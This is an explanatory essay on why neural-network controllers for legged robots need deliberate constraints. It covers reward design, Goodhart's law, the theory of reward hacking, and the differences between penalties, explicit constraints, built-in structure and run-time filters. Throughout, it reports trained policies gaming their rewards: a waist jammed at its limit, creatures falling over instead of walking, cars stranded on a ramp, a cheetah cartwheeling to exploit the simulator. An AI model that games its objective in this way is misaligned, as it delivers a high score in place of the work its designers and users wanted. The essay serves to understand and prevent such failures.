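# Why neural-network robot controllers need deliberate constraints

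## What is a learned robot controller, and when is its solution pathological?

A robot controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. For most of the history of walking machines, engineers wrote that program by hand, using simplified physical models of the robot. A learned controller instead uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers by trial and error. Researchers call such a network a *policy*. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to produce controllers for walking and for getting up after a fall. The networks are small, with fewer than 10 million parameters, because they have to run in real time.

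Training keeps whatever behaviour earns the highest score. Much of that behaviour is good, and learned policies cope well with rough ground that hand-written controllers handle poorly. But training also keeps some behaviour that no engineer would accept.

### The control loop

The Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, is a convenient example because *FlashSAC* (2026), a paper on a faster training method, gives most of its controller's settings. Fifty times a second, the policy network receives 96 numbers: the body's angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the operator's commanded speed and turning rate, the angle and velocity of every joint, and the network's own previous output. No sensor on the robot measures forward speed directly, so a second network estimates it from recent readings. The policy network then returns 29 numbers, one for each joint. By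 the usual convention, which *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) sets out, each number is an offset that is added to the joint's default angle to give a target angle. The G1's default knee angle is 0.42 radians, or about 24 degrees.

Motors produce torque, so something has to convert angles into torques. On the G1 a proportional-derivative (PD) controller does this 200 times a second:

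$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle, $\dot{q}$ its velocity, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. The first term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. For the G1's knee, $K_p$ is 99.08 and $K_d$ is 6.311. If the knee is at rest and the target is 0.2 radians away, the torque is 99.08 × 0.2, or about 19.8 newton-metres. If the knee is turning toward the target at 1 radian per second, damping reduces that torque by about 6.3 newton-metres.

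A target angle therefore controls a joint's torque more than its final position. If an obstacle blocks the knee, the motor keeps applying the 19.8 newton-metres for as long as the target stays the same, so a policy can press a joint against its mechanical stop indefinitely. A policy also trains with the PD controller in the loop and comes to depend on its gains. *ECO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, reports that poorly matched gains can make a policy behave quite differently on the physical robot than in simulation, and that high ankle gains caused instability when the foot touched the ground. Designers accept these complications because, as Frey and colleagues explain, a policy that outputs positions explores more easily during training than one that outputs torques.

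### What training maximises

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that determines what happens next, including quantities such as friction that no sensor reports. The network sees only part of it. An *action* is one set of outputs, and a policy is a rule that maps what the network sees to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A *simulator* is a program that computes the next state from the present one and the torques. The *reward* is a number that the designer's code calculates at each time step. Training maximises the expected value of the *discounted return*,

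$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. An *optimal* policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. The word carries no other praise.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal with a discount factor of $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second. At those settings, a reward one second away counts for 61 per cent of its value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent. Gearbox damage that builds up over weeks is left out of the sum of discounted rewards unless the designer includes an immediate quantity as a proxy for it.

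Reinforcement learning raises the return by randomly varying the policy's actions and making the ones that turned out better than expected more likely. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and updated the policy 1,500 times. The robots took about 147 million steps in under 20 minutes, equivalent to 34 days of experience for a single robot. Other projects train for many more steps. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) used 1.97 billion for each policy, or about fifteen months of robot time.

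Evolutionary search works on a population of controllers instead. It scores each one over a whole trial, so it needs no reward at each step. It then discards the worst and makes new candidates by altering or combining the better ones.

### Pathological and degenerate solutions

Designers cannot write "a safe and useful walk" as a formula, so they compute something close to it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026), a study of one simulated humanoid, defines a *proxy* as a computable quantity used in place of a physical target to steer or judge learning. A *pathological solution* is behaviour that scores well in training but that the designer would reject. If it has collapsed into something trivial or extreme, it is also a *degenerate solution*. Bora's humanoid produced one of each kind. In training to lift one leg, it kept both feet on the floor, where it was unlikely to fall. On rough terrain,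 after Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation, the waist stayed at its 45-degree limit at every time step.

An undertrained policy also moves badly, but it scores badly too, and more training usually helps. The policy with the twisted waist scored better than the corrected version, so anyone who read only the training logs would have kept it. It earned a reward of 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected version, and its fall rate was 2.8 per cent, against 5.3 per cent. The fall rates are the fairer comparison because the two policies were trained under different rewards.

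Some behaviors are harder to classify as pathological or undertrained. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes a humanoid that, early in training, repeatedly hopped with both feet off the ground instead of stepping, but only when commanded to walk backwards. The early timing suggests undertraining, but the paper treats the hopping as a degeneracy and adds a penalty against it. Continuing to train under the unchanged reward would be a direct check. If the hopping persisted while the return climbed, it would be pathological.

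Software faults can imitate a bad policy. Bora's test script pushed all the simulated robots at the same moment in their stride, and it recorded falls in 88 per cent of them after a push of 0.5 metres per second from one side, but in only 50 per cent after a push of 2.0 from that side. Once Bora randomised the timing, harder pushes caused more falls, as one would expect. The policy had been the same throughout. (A fault in the simulator itself is another matter, since training can build a whole gait around it.)

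A controller can also behave oddly and still do its job. Rudin and colleagues put no preference for any gait into their reward, yet their policies always converged on a trot. The policies often also dragged a leg or carried the body too high or too low. Nobody had specified any of these behaviours, but the team kept the trot and adjusted the reward weights to remove the others. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) places unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from a robot arm flipping a brick it should have stacked to Move 37, the pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts. Krakovna and colleagues add that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Calling a solution pathological is thus a designer's judgement, which can't be made from the motion alone. For example, a low crouch might be a defect in a delivery robot but sensible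 in a tunnel.

### Why an irrational-looking solution can be optimal

A robot that walks with its waist jammed against the stop looks broken to an engineer, because stops wear out and a twisted torso is awkward for carrying things. But training optimizes only the return. If the return doesn't penalize twisting, and twisting raises it even slightly in some other way, then twisting is the right answer to the problem as the designer posed it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore attribute the fault to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. They also point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so better algorithms can make careful specification more important.

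The general principle is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 in an article on monetary policy. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often this happens. They generated small artificial decision problems, such as grid mazes and random tables of transitions, and drew two reward functions at random for each. One was the true reward, and blends of the two in varying proportions served as proxies for it. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard while tracking the true return. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell.

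Their explanation is geometric. One can describe a policy by how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. The expected return is then the sum of those frequencies weighted by the rewards. All possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction across it. If the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is less than a right angle, increasing the proxy return almost always increases the true return too, at least at first. When optimization reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and the proxy return can then keep rising while the true return falls.

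The same pattern of failure applies to robots, so early progress on a proxy is weak evidence about what further optimisation will bring. The 19.3 per cent figure does not apply, because the test problems had a few hundred states at most and real designers do not choose their proxies at random. The figure also leaves out proxies that mislead from the start, because it counts only cases with an initial rise.

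### A robot rewarded only for speed

Suppose a humanoid like the G1 is rewarded at each step only for its forward speed, $r_t = v_x$. This reward discourages lying on the floor, where the robot would make little headway, but it doesn't encourage much of the other behavior we want. The reward table in *FlashSAC* gives an idea of how much is missing, since only three of its 25 terms concern the commanded velocity.

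| What the speed reward omits | Behaviour that then costs nothing | Penalties in *FlashSAC* |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | A deep crouch, a tilted or twisted torso | Tilt of the body; distance of the joints from the default pose |
| Motor wear | Abrupt changes of command, joints held at their limits | Change in action from one step to the next; joint acceleration; angles beyond a soft limit |
| Energy use | Hard work by the motors for a trivial gain in speed | Joint torque multiplied by joint velocity |
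| Contact with the ground | Sliding or stamping feet, support from knees or hands | Foot speed during contact; vertical force above 700 newtons; contact anywhere but the ankles |

These omissions affect how robots move even when the reward covers much more than speed. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) notes that learned gaits often look overly crouched or waste energy. In *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), removing either the reward term for foot height or the term against stumbling made a humanoid move faster but with dangerous spikes in impact force, and a reward for speed alone would favor that faster motion.

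### Four forms of deliberate constraint

A *deliberate constraint*, in the broad sense, is anything a designer adds to restrict what a controller can learn or do. Constraints take four forms, any of which can be used to limit how far a robot's knee bends.

A *penalty* subtracts from the reward: $r_t = v_x - w\,c_t$, where $c_t$ measures how far the knee has gone past its limit and $w$ is a weight. The policy will keep violating the limit if the extra speed adds more to the reward than the penalty subtracts. Choosing $w$ is largely a matter of trial and error. In *FlashSAC*, the penalty on abrupt changes of action needed a weight fifty times larger under the paper's own algorithm than under proximal policy optimisation, the standard algorithm, on the same robot.

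An *explicit constraint* is separate from the reward and has its own threshold. Training maximises the expected return subject to a condition, for instance that the knee exceeds its limit in no more than 1 per cent of time steps, and extra speed cannot make up for more violations than that. *ECO* ("energy-constrained optimization") applies the idea to energy use.

*Built-in structure* limits what the network can express or favours some solutions before learning starts. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) maps the full range of each output onto the joint's physical range, so the network cannot command a target outside it. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) adjusts the target as a joint nears its stop, so that the PD torque toward the stop falls to zero by the time the joint reaches it. Left-right symmetry is another example. Recorded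 movements also favour some solutions, but usually through a term in the reward.

A *run-time filter* sits between the trained policy and the motors and changes any command that would break a limit, leaving the network itself unchanged. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* builds its filter from control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a system inside a set of safe states. Filters are optional. Rudin and colleagues sent their policy's outputs to ANYmal's motors with no filtering or constraint checks, though they capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second.

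## Why does training produce behaviour that nobody asked for?

An operator usually steers a walking robot by setting its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. A humanoid such as the G1 has 29 joints, so it can follow those three commands about equally well with many different movements. Roboticists call such a body *redundant*. The arms can hang or stick out, and the waist can face forward or to one side, without much effect on the robot's speed. If all these movements earn nearly the same reward, a small advantage, such as slightly better balance from holding the torso off-centre, determines which one the robot learns. The designer probably never thought about that advantage or wrote it into the reward.

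*Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) illustrates how many ways a single robot body can move. Its robot is modelled on TARS, the slab-shaped robot from the film *Interstellar*. Its designers had derived a walking gait and a rolling gait analytically, but training produced a different walk, in which the outer legs stepped while the inner legs mostly hovered for balance. When the robot started facing away from its target heading, one side stayed mostly upright while the other swung. The robot hopped like a frog when the reward for heading dominated, and rocked in place when the reward for angular velocity dominated.

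Redundancy can also make learning easier. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes a physical six-legged robot that learned to walk within 20 minutes from a reward with only a speed term. It never fell, because its extra legs kept it stable. A four-legged robot that learned in about the same time also needed a reward term for orientation and a separate policy for getting up. Redundancy leaves part of the behaviour undetermined, but it doesn't cause bad behaviour by itself. On a stable six-legged body, most of the possibilities are harmless.

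### An unrewarded joint settles at its limit

Bora gives a simple account of what happens to a joint that the reward leaves out. The reward has no term in the joint's angle $q$, but the return may still depend on it, since turning the waist shifts the body's weight. With the rest of the policy held fixed, this incidental effect can be written as $g(q)$. If $g$ rises across the joint's whole range, the best angle is the largest the mechanical stop allows, and if $g$ falls across the range, it is the smallest. The steepness of the slope doesn't change the best angle, although a learner may take longer to find it when the slope is slight.

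The usual remedy is a quadratic penalty for leaving a preferred angle $q_0$. The objective then becomes

$$f(q) = g(q) - \mu\,(q - q_0)^2$$

and its slope is $g'(q) - 2\mu\,(q - q_0)$. The penalty pulls harder the further the joint strays. The best angle lies short of the upper limit $q_{\max}$ if the pull there exceeds the incidental gain, that is, if $|g'| < 2\mu\,(q_{\max} - q_0)$.

Suppose the incidental gain is 0.4 units of reward per radian, the preferred angle is zero and the limit is 0.785 radians, or 45 degrees. Setting the slope to zero gives $q = 0.4/(2\mu) = 0.2/\mu$. With $\mu = 0.1$, this is 2 radians, well past the limit, so the joint stays at 0.785. With $\mu = 1$, it settles at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Below $\mu \approx 0.25$, the penalty has no effect on the final posture, and a designer who tried a small weight and saw no change might wrongly conclude that this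 kind of penalty doesn't work. Above that value, the joint settles closer to zero as the weight grows but never reaches it, and is still 0.02 radians away at $\mu = 10$.

Bora adds that the quadratic makes the objective strictly concave, so it has a single peak. That holds for the straight-line $g$ in this example, but in general it requires the curvature $g''$ to stay below $2\mu$. If $g$ bends upward more sharply, the best angle still lies inside the range, but the objective may have several peaks, and training could settle on a lower one.

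The more important assumption is that $g$ only rises or only falls over the whole range. This is implausible for a knee, because some bending helps a robot walk but too much makes it collapse. The joints at risk are those the task barely uses, such as the waist and arms. The same argument applies to motor commands, which is one reason learned controllers favour extreme commands.

In Bora's own case, the simulated humanoid had no joint that turns the legs about a vertical axis, but its waist penalty came from the reward for a robot that has one. Bora therefore removed the waist penalty on rough terrain. The resulting policy had the jammed waist described earlier, and it beat the corrected version on both reward and fall rate. The waist angle had zero variance, which fits the theory well, because a joint held in place by opposing effects should wobble a little as the robot walks. Bora did not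 measure $g$, so nobody knows what the robot gained by twisting, though the lower fall rate suggests it may have been balance.

In the final version, Bora made the waist angle a command. The policy receives a target angle, which is zero half the time and otherwise up to 0.7 radians in either direction, and earns reward for matching it. When commanded to hold 34 degrees, a policy trained this way kept the waist between 28 and 36 degrees. Bora's general rule is that every motorised joint needs a reward term, either a penalty or a target, as well as a barrier near its limits.

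Other projects already follow much of this rule. *PROOF* (2026), which trains a controller for the four-legged Unitree Go2, uses a quadratic penalty with a weight of 0.0025 on all the joints and an additional 0.2, eighty times as much, on the hips. Hip joints on such robots swing the legs sideways, and forward walking does little to determine that angle. Another term adds a penalty of 10 units per radian beyond a soft limit. On its own, this term would stop the waist in the worked example at the soft limit and leave it there, since 10 exceeds 0.4 but the penalty is zero inside the limit. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) penalises a humanoid's arms only when they move more than a threshold amount from their default positions. By Bora's argument, any steady incidental gain would carry the arms to roughly that threshold.

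### A smooth tracking reward permits slow drift

Even when a reward term covers a joint or the whole body, it can still end up in the wrong place. Most locomotion rewards use a bell-shaped function to score how closely the robot matches a commanded velocity. When the command is to stand still, the function is $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the speed of drift. Designers like it because it is smooth and stays between 0 and 1, but it is nearly flat near its peak, so slow drift loses little reward. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a robot that drifts at 0.2 metres per second still receives 85 per cent of the reward.

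Bora shows that the flat top of the tracking reward's bell curve makes some drift inevitable whenever drifting brings a benefit proportional to speed, for instance because a robot balances more easily while stepping slightly forward. Near zero, the loss from the bell curve grows with the square of the speed, so at low enough speeds it is smaller than the proportional gain. If drifting is worth 0.2 units per metre per second, a robot moving at 0.025 metres per second loses 0.0025 from the tracking reward and gains 0.005 from easier balance, so standing still is not optimal. Bora's humanoid crept forward whenever it received a command of zero.

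The fix is a penalty proportional to speed, $-\lambda|v|$, which has a sharp corner at zero, where the bell curve is flat. Standing still is then a local optimum as long as $\lambda$ exceeds the slope of the side benefit. Bora used a weight of 1.5, applied only on zero commands, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. The same kind of penalty would bring the waist in the earlier example exactly to zero with any $\lambda$ above 0.4, which no quadratic penalty can do. However, it also penalises useful movement at a constant rate, which is a good reason to apply it only when the robot should be at rest.

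The propositions are elementary calculus and need no experiment, but the measurements are much weaker evidence. Bora worked alone, on one simulated humanoid with one training seed, and took the actuator limits from the simulation instead of from the intended motors. A gap of 2.5 percentage points in fall rate between two runs could be luck. The waist was at its stop on every step, which is harder to attribute to chance, but a result from one joint doesn't show how often real rewards leave a joint with a steady incidental slope.

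### Omitted quantities in general

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a similar result for many quantities at once. (They call the AI agent a "robot", but they mean any optimiser.) In their model, the designer wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the proxy counts only some of them. The attributes compete for a common resource, so at the limit of what is feasible, raising one means lowering another. If optimisation converges under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it would free some of the resource for an attribute that the proxy counts, and the proxy would rise, so the optimisation could not have converged.

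Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their stronger theorem, under which the designer ends up arbitrarily badly off, needs two more conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. Typically in such cases, each attribute brings diminishing returns and takes increasing resources to provide.

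This carries over only partly to a legged robot. Speed and gearbox life do compete, because hard accelerations wear out gears, so rewarding speed alone will probably shorten the gearbox's life. But a gearbox can at worst break, and Bora's waist can't turn past 45 degrees, so the "arbitrarily badly off" result does not apply literally. The attributes of a walking robot also do not always compete. A level body may make fast walking easier, in which case a designer can get it without including it in the reward. Perhaps this is why Rudin and colleagues obtained a usable trot without asking for one.

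Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. If the optimiser must keep the omitted attributes at their starting values, improving a suitable proxy also improves the outcome the designer wants. Alternatively, the designer can replace the proxy at short intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to how much of the resource they use. This guarantees improvement for small steps, provided that the optimiser never wastes the resource. Locomotion engineers already do something similar when they train a policy, watch it and add a reward term for whatever looks wrong. But the guarantee doesn't cover their method, because a retrained policy may move quite differently from the previous one.

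### Why a safe proxy is so rare

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy reward can leave out some detail and still be safe to optimise. It defines a proxy and a true reward function as *hackable* if there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for the attic and the bedroom alone is safe, because increasing it never makes the house dirtier overall. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. A reward can also be hackable when the rooms differ in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for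 each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen.

This robot has only eight possible policies. For the much larger set of all policies that assign probabilities to actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. This follows from the geometry that Karwowski and colleagues also used, in which the possible policies form a solid and each reward is a direction across it. If two directions differ even slightly, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. This is still true among policies that score nearly optimally on the proxy, because small steps in every direction remain possible there. In a finite set of policies,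 however, safe and non-trivial proxies always exist.

A robot's policy network falls between these cases. It can represent infinitely many policies because its outputs vary continuously, but its fixed size prevents it from representing every policy. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a given locomotion reward is hackable. In practice, a weighted sum of 25 terms is unlikely to rank every possible gait exactly as its designer would. Limiting joint angles removes some bad policies but leaves a continuous range of others, so the problem remains.

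Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is also very demanding. A single obscure pair of gaits is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never come near either of them. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and they think hacking has usually been avoidable in practice with some care. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly describes the known exploits of flawed rewards as unintended but typically benign.

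### Stronger optimisation and sudden changes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied when a flawed proxy does harm. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy, using networks whose parameter counts differed by factors of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size.

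In one traffic task, the policy controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The goal is a short average commute, but training rewards a high average speed. Small networks merged the cars and slowed the surrounding traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. The average speed rose because the cars already on the highway outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake, but the commutes of the stranded passengers grew indefinitely.

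The kind of mistake seems to have mattered. Four of the nine proxies contained the right quantities with the wrong weights, and only one of these lowered the true reward. The other five substituted a different quantity or measured only part of the system, and four of them lowered it. For a robot, this would suggest that leaving out gearbox wear is more dangerous than giving it somewhat too little weight. But there were only nine cases, all made by hand, and one proxy that had seemed harmless, for the Atari game, lowered the true reward when training ran for longer.

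None of the four settings involves a legged robot or an arm, and the networks on robots are small. Still, Pan and colleagues found similar effects from longer training, finer control over actions and better observations, all of which robotics teams routinely pursue. A sudden change would be especially awkward for these teams, because a team that approves a gait after 1,500 updates has learned little about the gait after 15,000. A strong correlation between proxy and true reward would offer little reassurance, since in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the correlation was clearly positive and the true reward still fell.

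*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives an example closer to a robot. It uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to imitate how a legged robot's motion sensor can fail under heavy impacts. When the runner moved fast enough and hit the ground hard enough, the simulation wrongly added a bonus of ten times the contact force to the reward. Runners trained with this bonus scored lower on the original reward than runners trained without it. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such a flaw on a robot-like body, but because the researchers planted the flaw, it doesn't show how often such flaws arise by accident.

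### Proxies that look right until training exploits them

Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow because, among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this kind of correlation to define reward hacking. The definition starts from a *base policy*, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the reward. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy.

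The definition was tested in several simulated tasks. For four of them, the table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy but kept close to the base policy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
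| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every row, training on the proxy alone did worse than not training at all, and staying near the base policy prevented this. The figures in the fourth column somewhat overstate the benefit, because they come from the best of several penalty strengths, which would be hard to pick without access to the true reward.

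A theorem explains why staying close helps. Let $r$ be the correlation under the base policy, and let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the improvements over the base policy in the two rewards, each measured in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the states and actions that the new policy visits differ from those of the base policy. With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the square root is 0.6, so any gain on the proxy above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a real gain. With $\chi^2 = 25$, the proxy has to improve by more than 3 standard deviations. Small changes to individual actions can add up to large values of $\chi^2$. In the insulin task, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step eventually took the patient's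 glucose far outside the healthy range.

A base policy is hard to find for a walking robot. A robot that starts with random network weights falls over. A hand-written controller or recorded human movement could serve instead, but the theorem applies only if the new policy visits only states that the base policy sometimes visits. For example, if the base policy never turns the waist to 45 degrees, the bound does not apply to a policy that holds it there.

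The threshold is also lenient. A robot that walks with a twisted waist might well beat a clumsy hand-written controller on everything its designer cares about. Its gait would then not count as reward hacking, even though the designer would still reject it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. Neither definition quite matches what an engineer means by a pathological gait. Which reward counts as the "true" one also depends on who is choosing. In their insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's costs as the true objective and the patient's health as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues did roughly the reverse.

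### Is the reward wrong, or did the learner fail?

In all of these results, the objective favours the unwanted behaviour. A robot can also move badly because training failed to find the best policy for a good objective. The two faults look alike in the robot's behaviour. If the objective is wrong, it needs a new reward term or a limit, and better training will only make the behaviour worse. Adding reward terms may not help when the training is at fault, which requires more exploration or a better starting point.

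*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how to check a reward function without any training, by comparing the returns of two trajectories, one of which any sensible person would prefer. The paper compared a car that crashes with a car that sits idle. Seven of the nine published reward functions gave the higher return to the crash, so no improvement in the learner could have made those seven safe.

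The same check works on a robot. An engineer can run a hand-designed gait in the simulator and compare its total reward with the learned policy's. If the learned policy scores higher, the objective is at fault, and if the hand-designed gait does, the learner missed something better. The robot must be able to perform the hand-designed gait, and both totals must use the discount factor from training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that the reward and the discount factor together determine which behaviour counts as better. Suppose a recovery step reduces the reward by 1 unit now and adds 2 units two seconds later, at 50 time steps a second. The later reward is worth 0.73 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 1.81 with a factor of 0.999, so the optimal policy takes the recovery step only with the higher factor.

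A badly chosen discount factor can mislead researchers for a long time. Many papers reported that reinforcement learning did poorly on Swimmer, a standard simulated benchmark, and that evolutionary methods did much better. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues, 2022) traced the gap to the discount factor and closed it by choosing a better one. The poor results were largely due to a flaw in the objective rather than a weakness of the learning algorithms.

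Bora's leg-lifting experiments probably show the opposite fault. To lift one leg, the humanoid has to shift its weight over the other, which means rolling the supporting leg by about 20 degrees. Bora played a corrected version of the movement directly through the joints, with no learned policy, and the foot stayed clear of the floor throughout. A policy that had to discover the shift from reward alone rolled the leg by only 1 to 3 degrees. So a good solution existed, but training did not find it. Bora compared joint angles, not returns, so there is a small possibility that the reward did favour the smaller roll. The fix was to feed the designed movement into the joint targets and let the policy learn corrections to it.

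The robot that rocked in place instead of rolling is harder to diagnose. According to *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, adjusting the reward alone never produced proper rolling. The robot rolled only after its designers added a reward for angular velocity and locked its outer joints at 90 degrees, which made it a kind of rimless wheel. Rocking might have been the true optimum of a reward dominated by spin, or a local optimum from which small random changes never led to rolling. Scoring the locked-joint roll under the earlier reward would show which it was.

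More exploration can often get training out of a local optimum. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a network playing the Atari game Seaquest got stuck at a low score and escaped when a rule increased its random actions. On a physical robot, random actions can cause falls and broken parts, which is one more reason to train in simulation.

Some learning algorithms produce unwanted behaviour because they favour actions whose value they have overestimated. Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return that will follow each action, and then adjust the policy toward the action with the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and the critic's estimate for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. At least one estimate is +1 three times in four, so the higher of the two averages 0.5 instead of 0. *Application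 of Stochastic Control Algorithms for the Improvement of the Electron Injection* (2024), a study of particle-accelerator control, sets out the general inequality and explains how the error spreads, because the critic learns each estimate partly from its other estimates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that the problem affects continuous control, the kind that robots use, and that it can make arbitrarily bad states look valuable.

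That paper's algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. It also adds noise to the actions when it updates the critics. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this gives neighbouring actions similar values, so the policy cannot exploit narrow peaks where the estimate is falsely high. Proximal policy optimisation, which Bora and many other locomotion researchers use, is less prone to this fault because it does not search for the action with the highest estimate.

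Improving the learner can expose a fault in the reward that weak training had hidden. Skalse and colleagues cite an example on HalfCheetah, where better optimisation produced a cartwheel that outscored all previous gaits by so much that it broke the simulator. The earlier gaits had looked reasonable at least partly because the learners had not found anything that scored higher. It is therefore worth comparing returns before improving the learner, even when the robot already walks well.

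## How do robots earn reward without doing the task?

Bora's twisted humanoid could walk, but in the plainest cases of reward hacking, a real or simulated robot earns its reward without doing the task at all. Most of the famous cases are short anecdotes, but each has a cause that a designer can look for.

### Falling over instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks. The search altered their bodies and neural-network controllers together and scored each creature by its average ground speed over a ten-second lifetime. Sims hoped for limbs or snakelike wriggling, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further.

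Tall creatures in Sims's speed test could score by falling over. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) explains that a fall turns a tall body's potential energy into speed. When a rigid column ten metres high tips over, its midpoint moves about five metres sideways. That averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds, without a controller. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so the fall no longer counted.

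Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. The search usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times higher without jumping. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. Both scores were proxies for jumping that would have worked for a body of fixed shape, but the search could change the shape.

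Sims and Krcah are both co-authors of the collection, so these accounts are first-hand. But Lehman and colleagues chose its 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" list, so it can't show how often such behavior occurs. Both cases ran only in simulation.

### The arm that flipped the brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had 7.5 seconds for each attempt. It learned nothing when rewarded only for stacked bricks, because random movements almost never stack a brick. The team added *shaping rewards*, extra rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 at each time step for having its fingers at the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 once the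 bricks are stacked. Other reward terms rise smoothly as the fingers near the brick and as the brick nears its destination.

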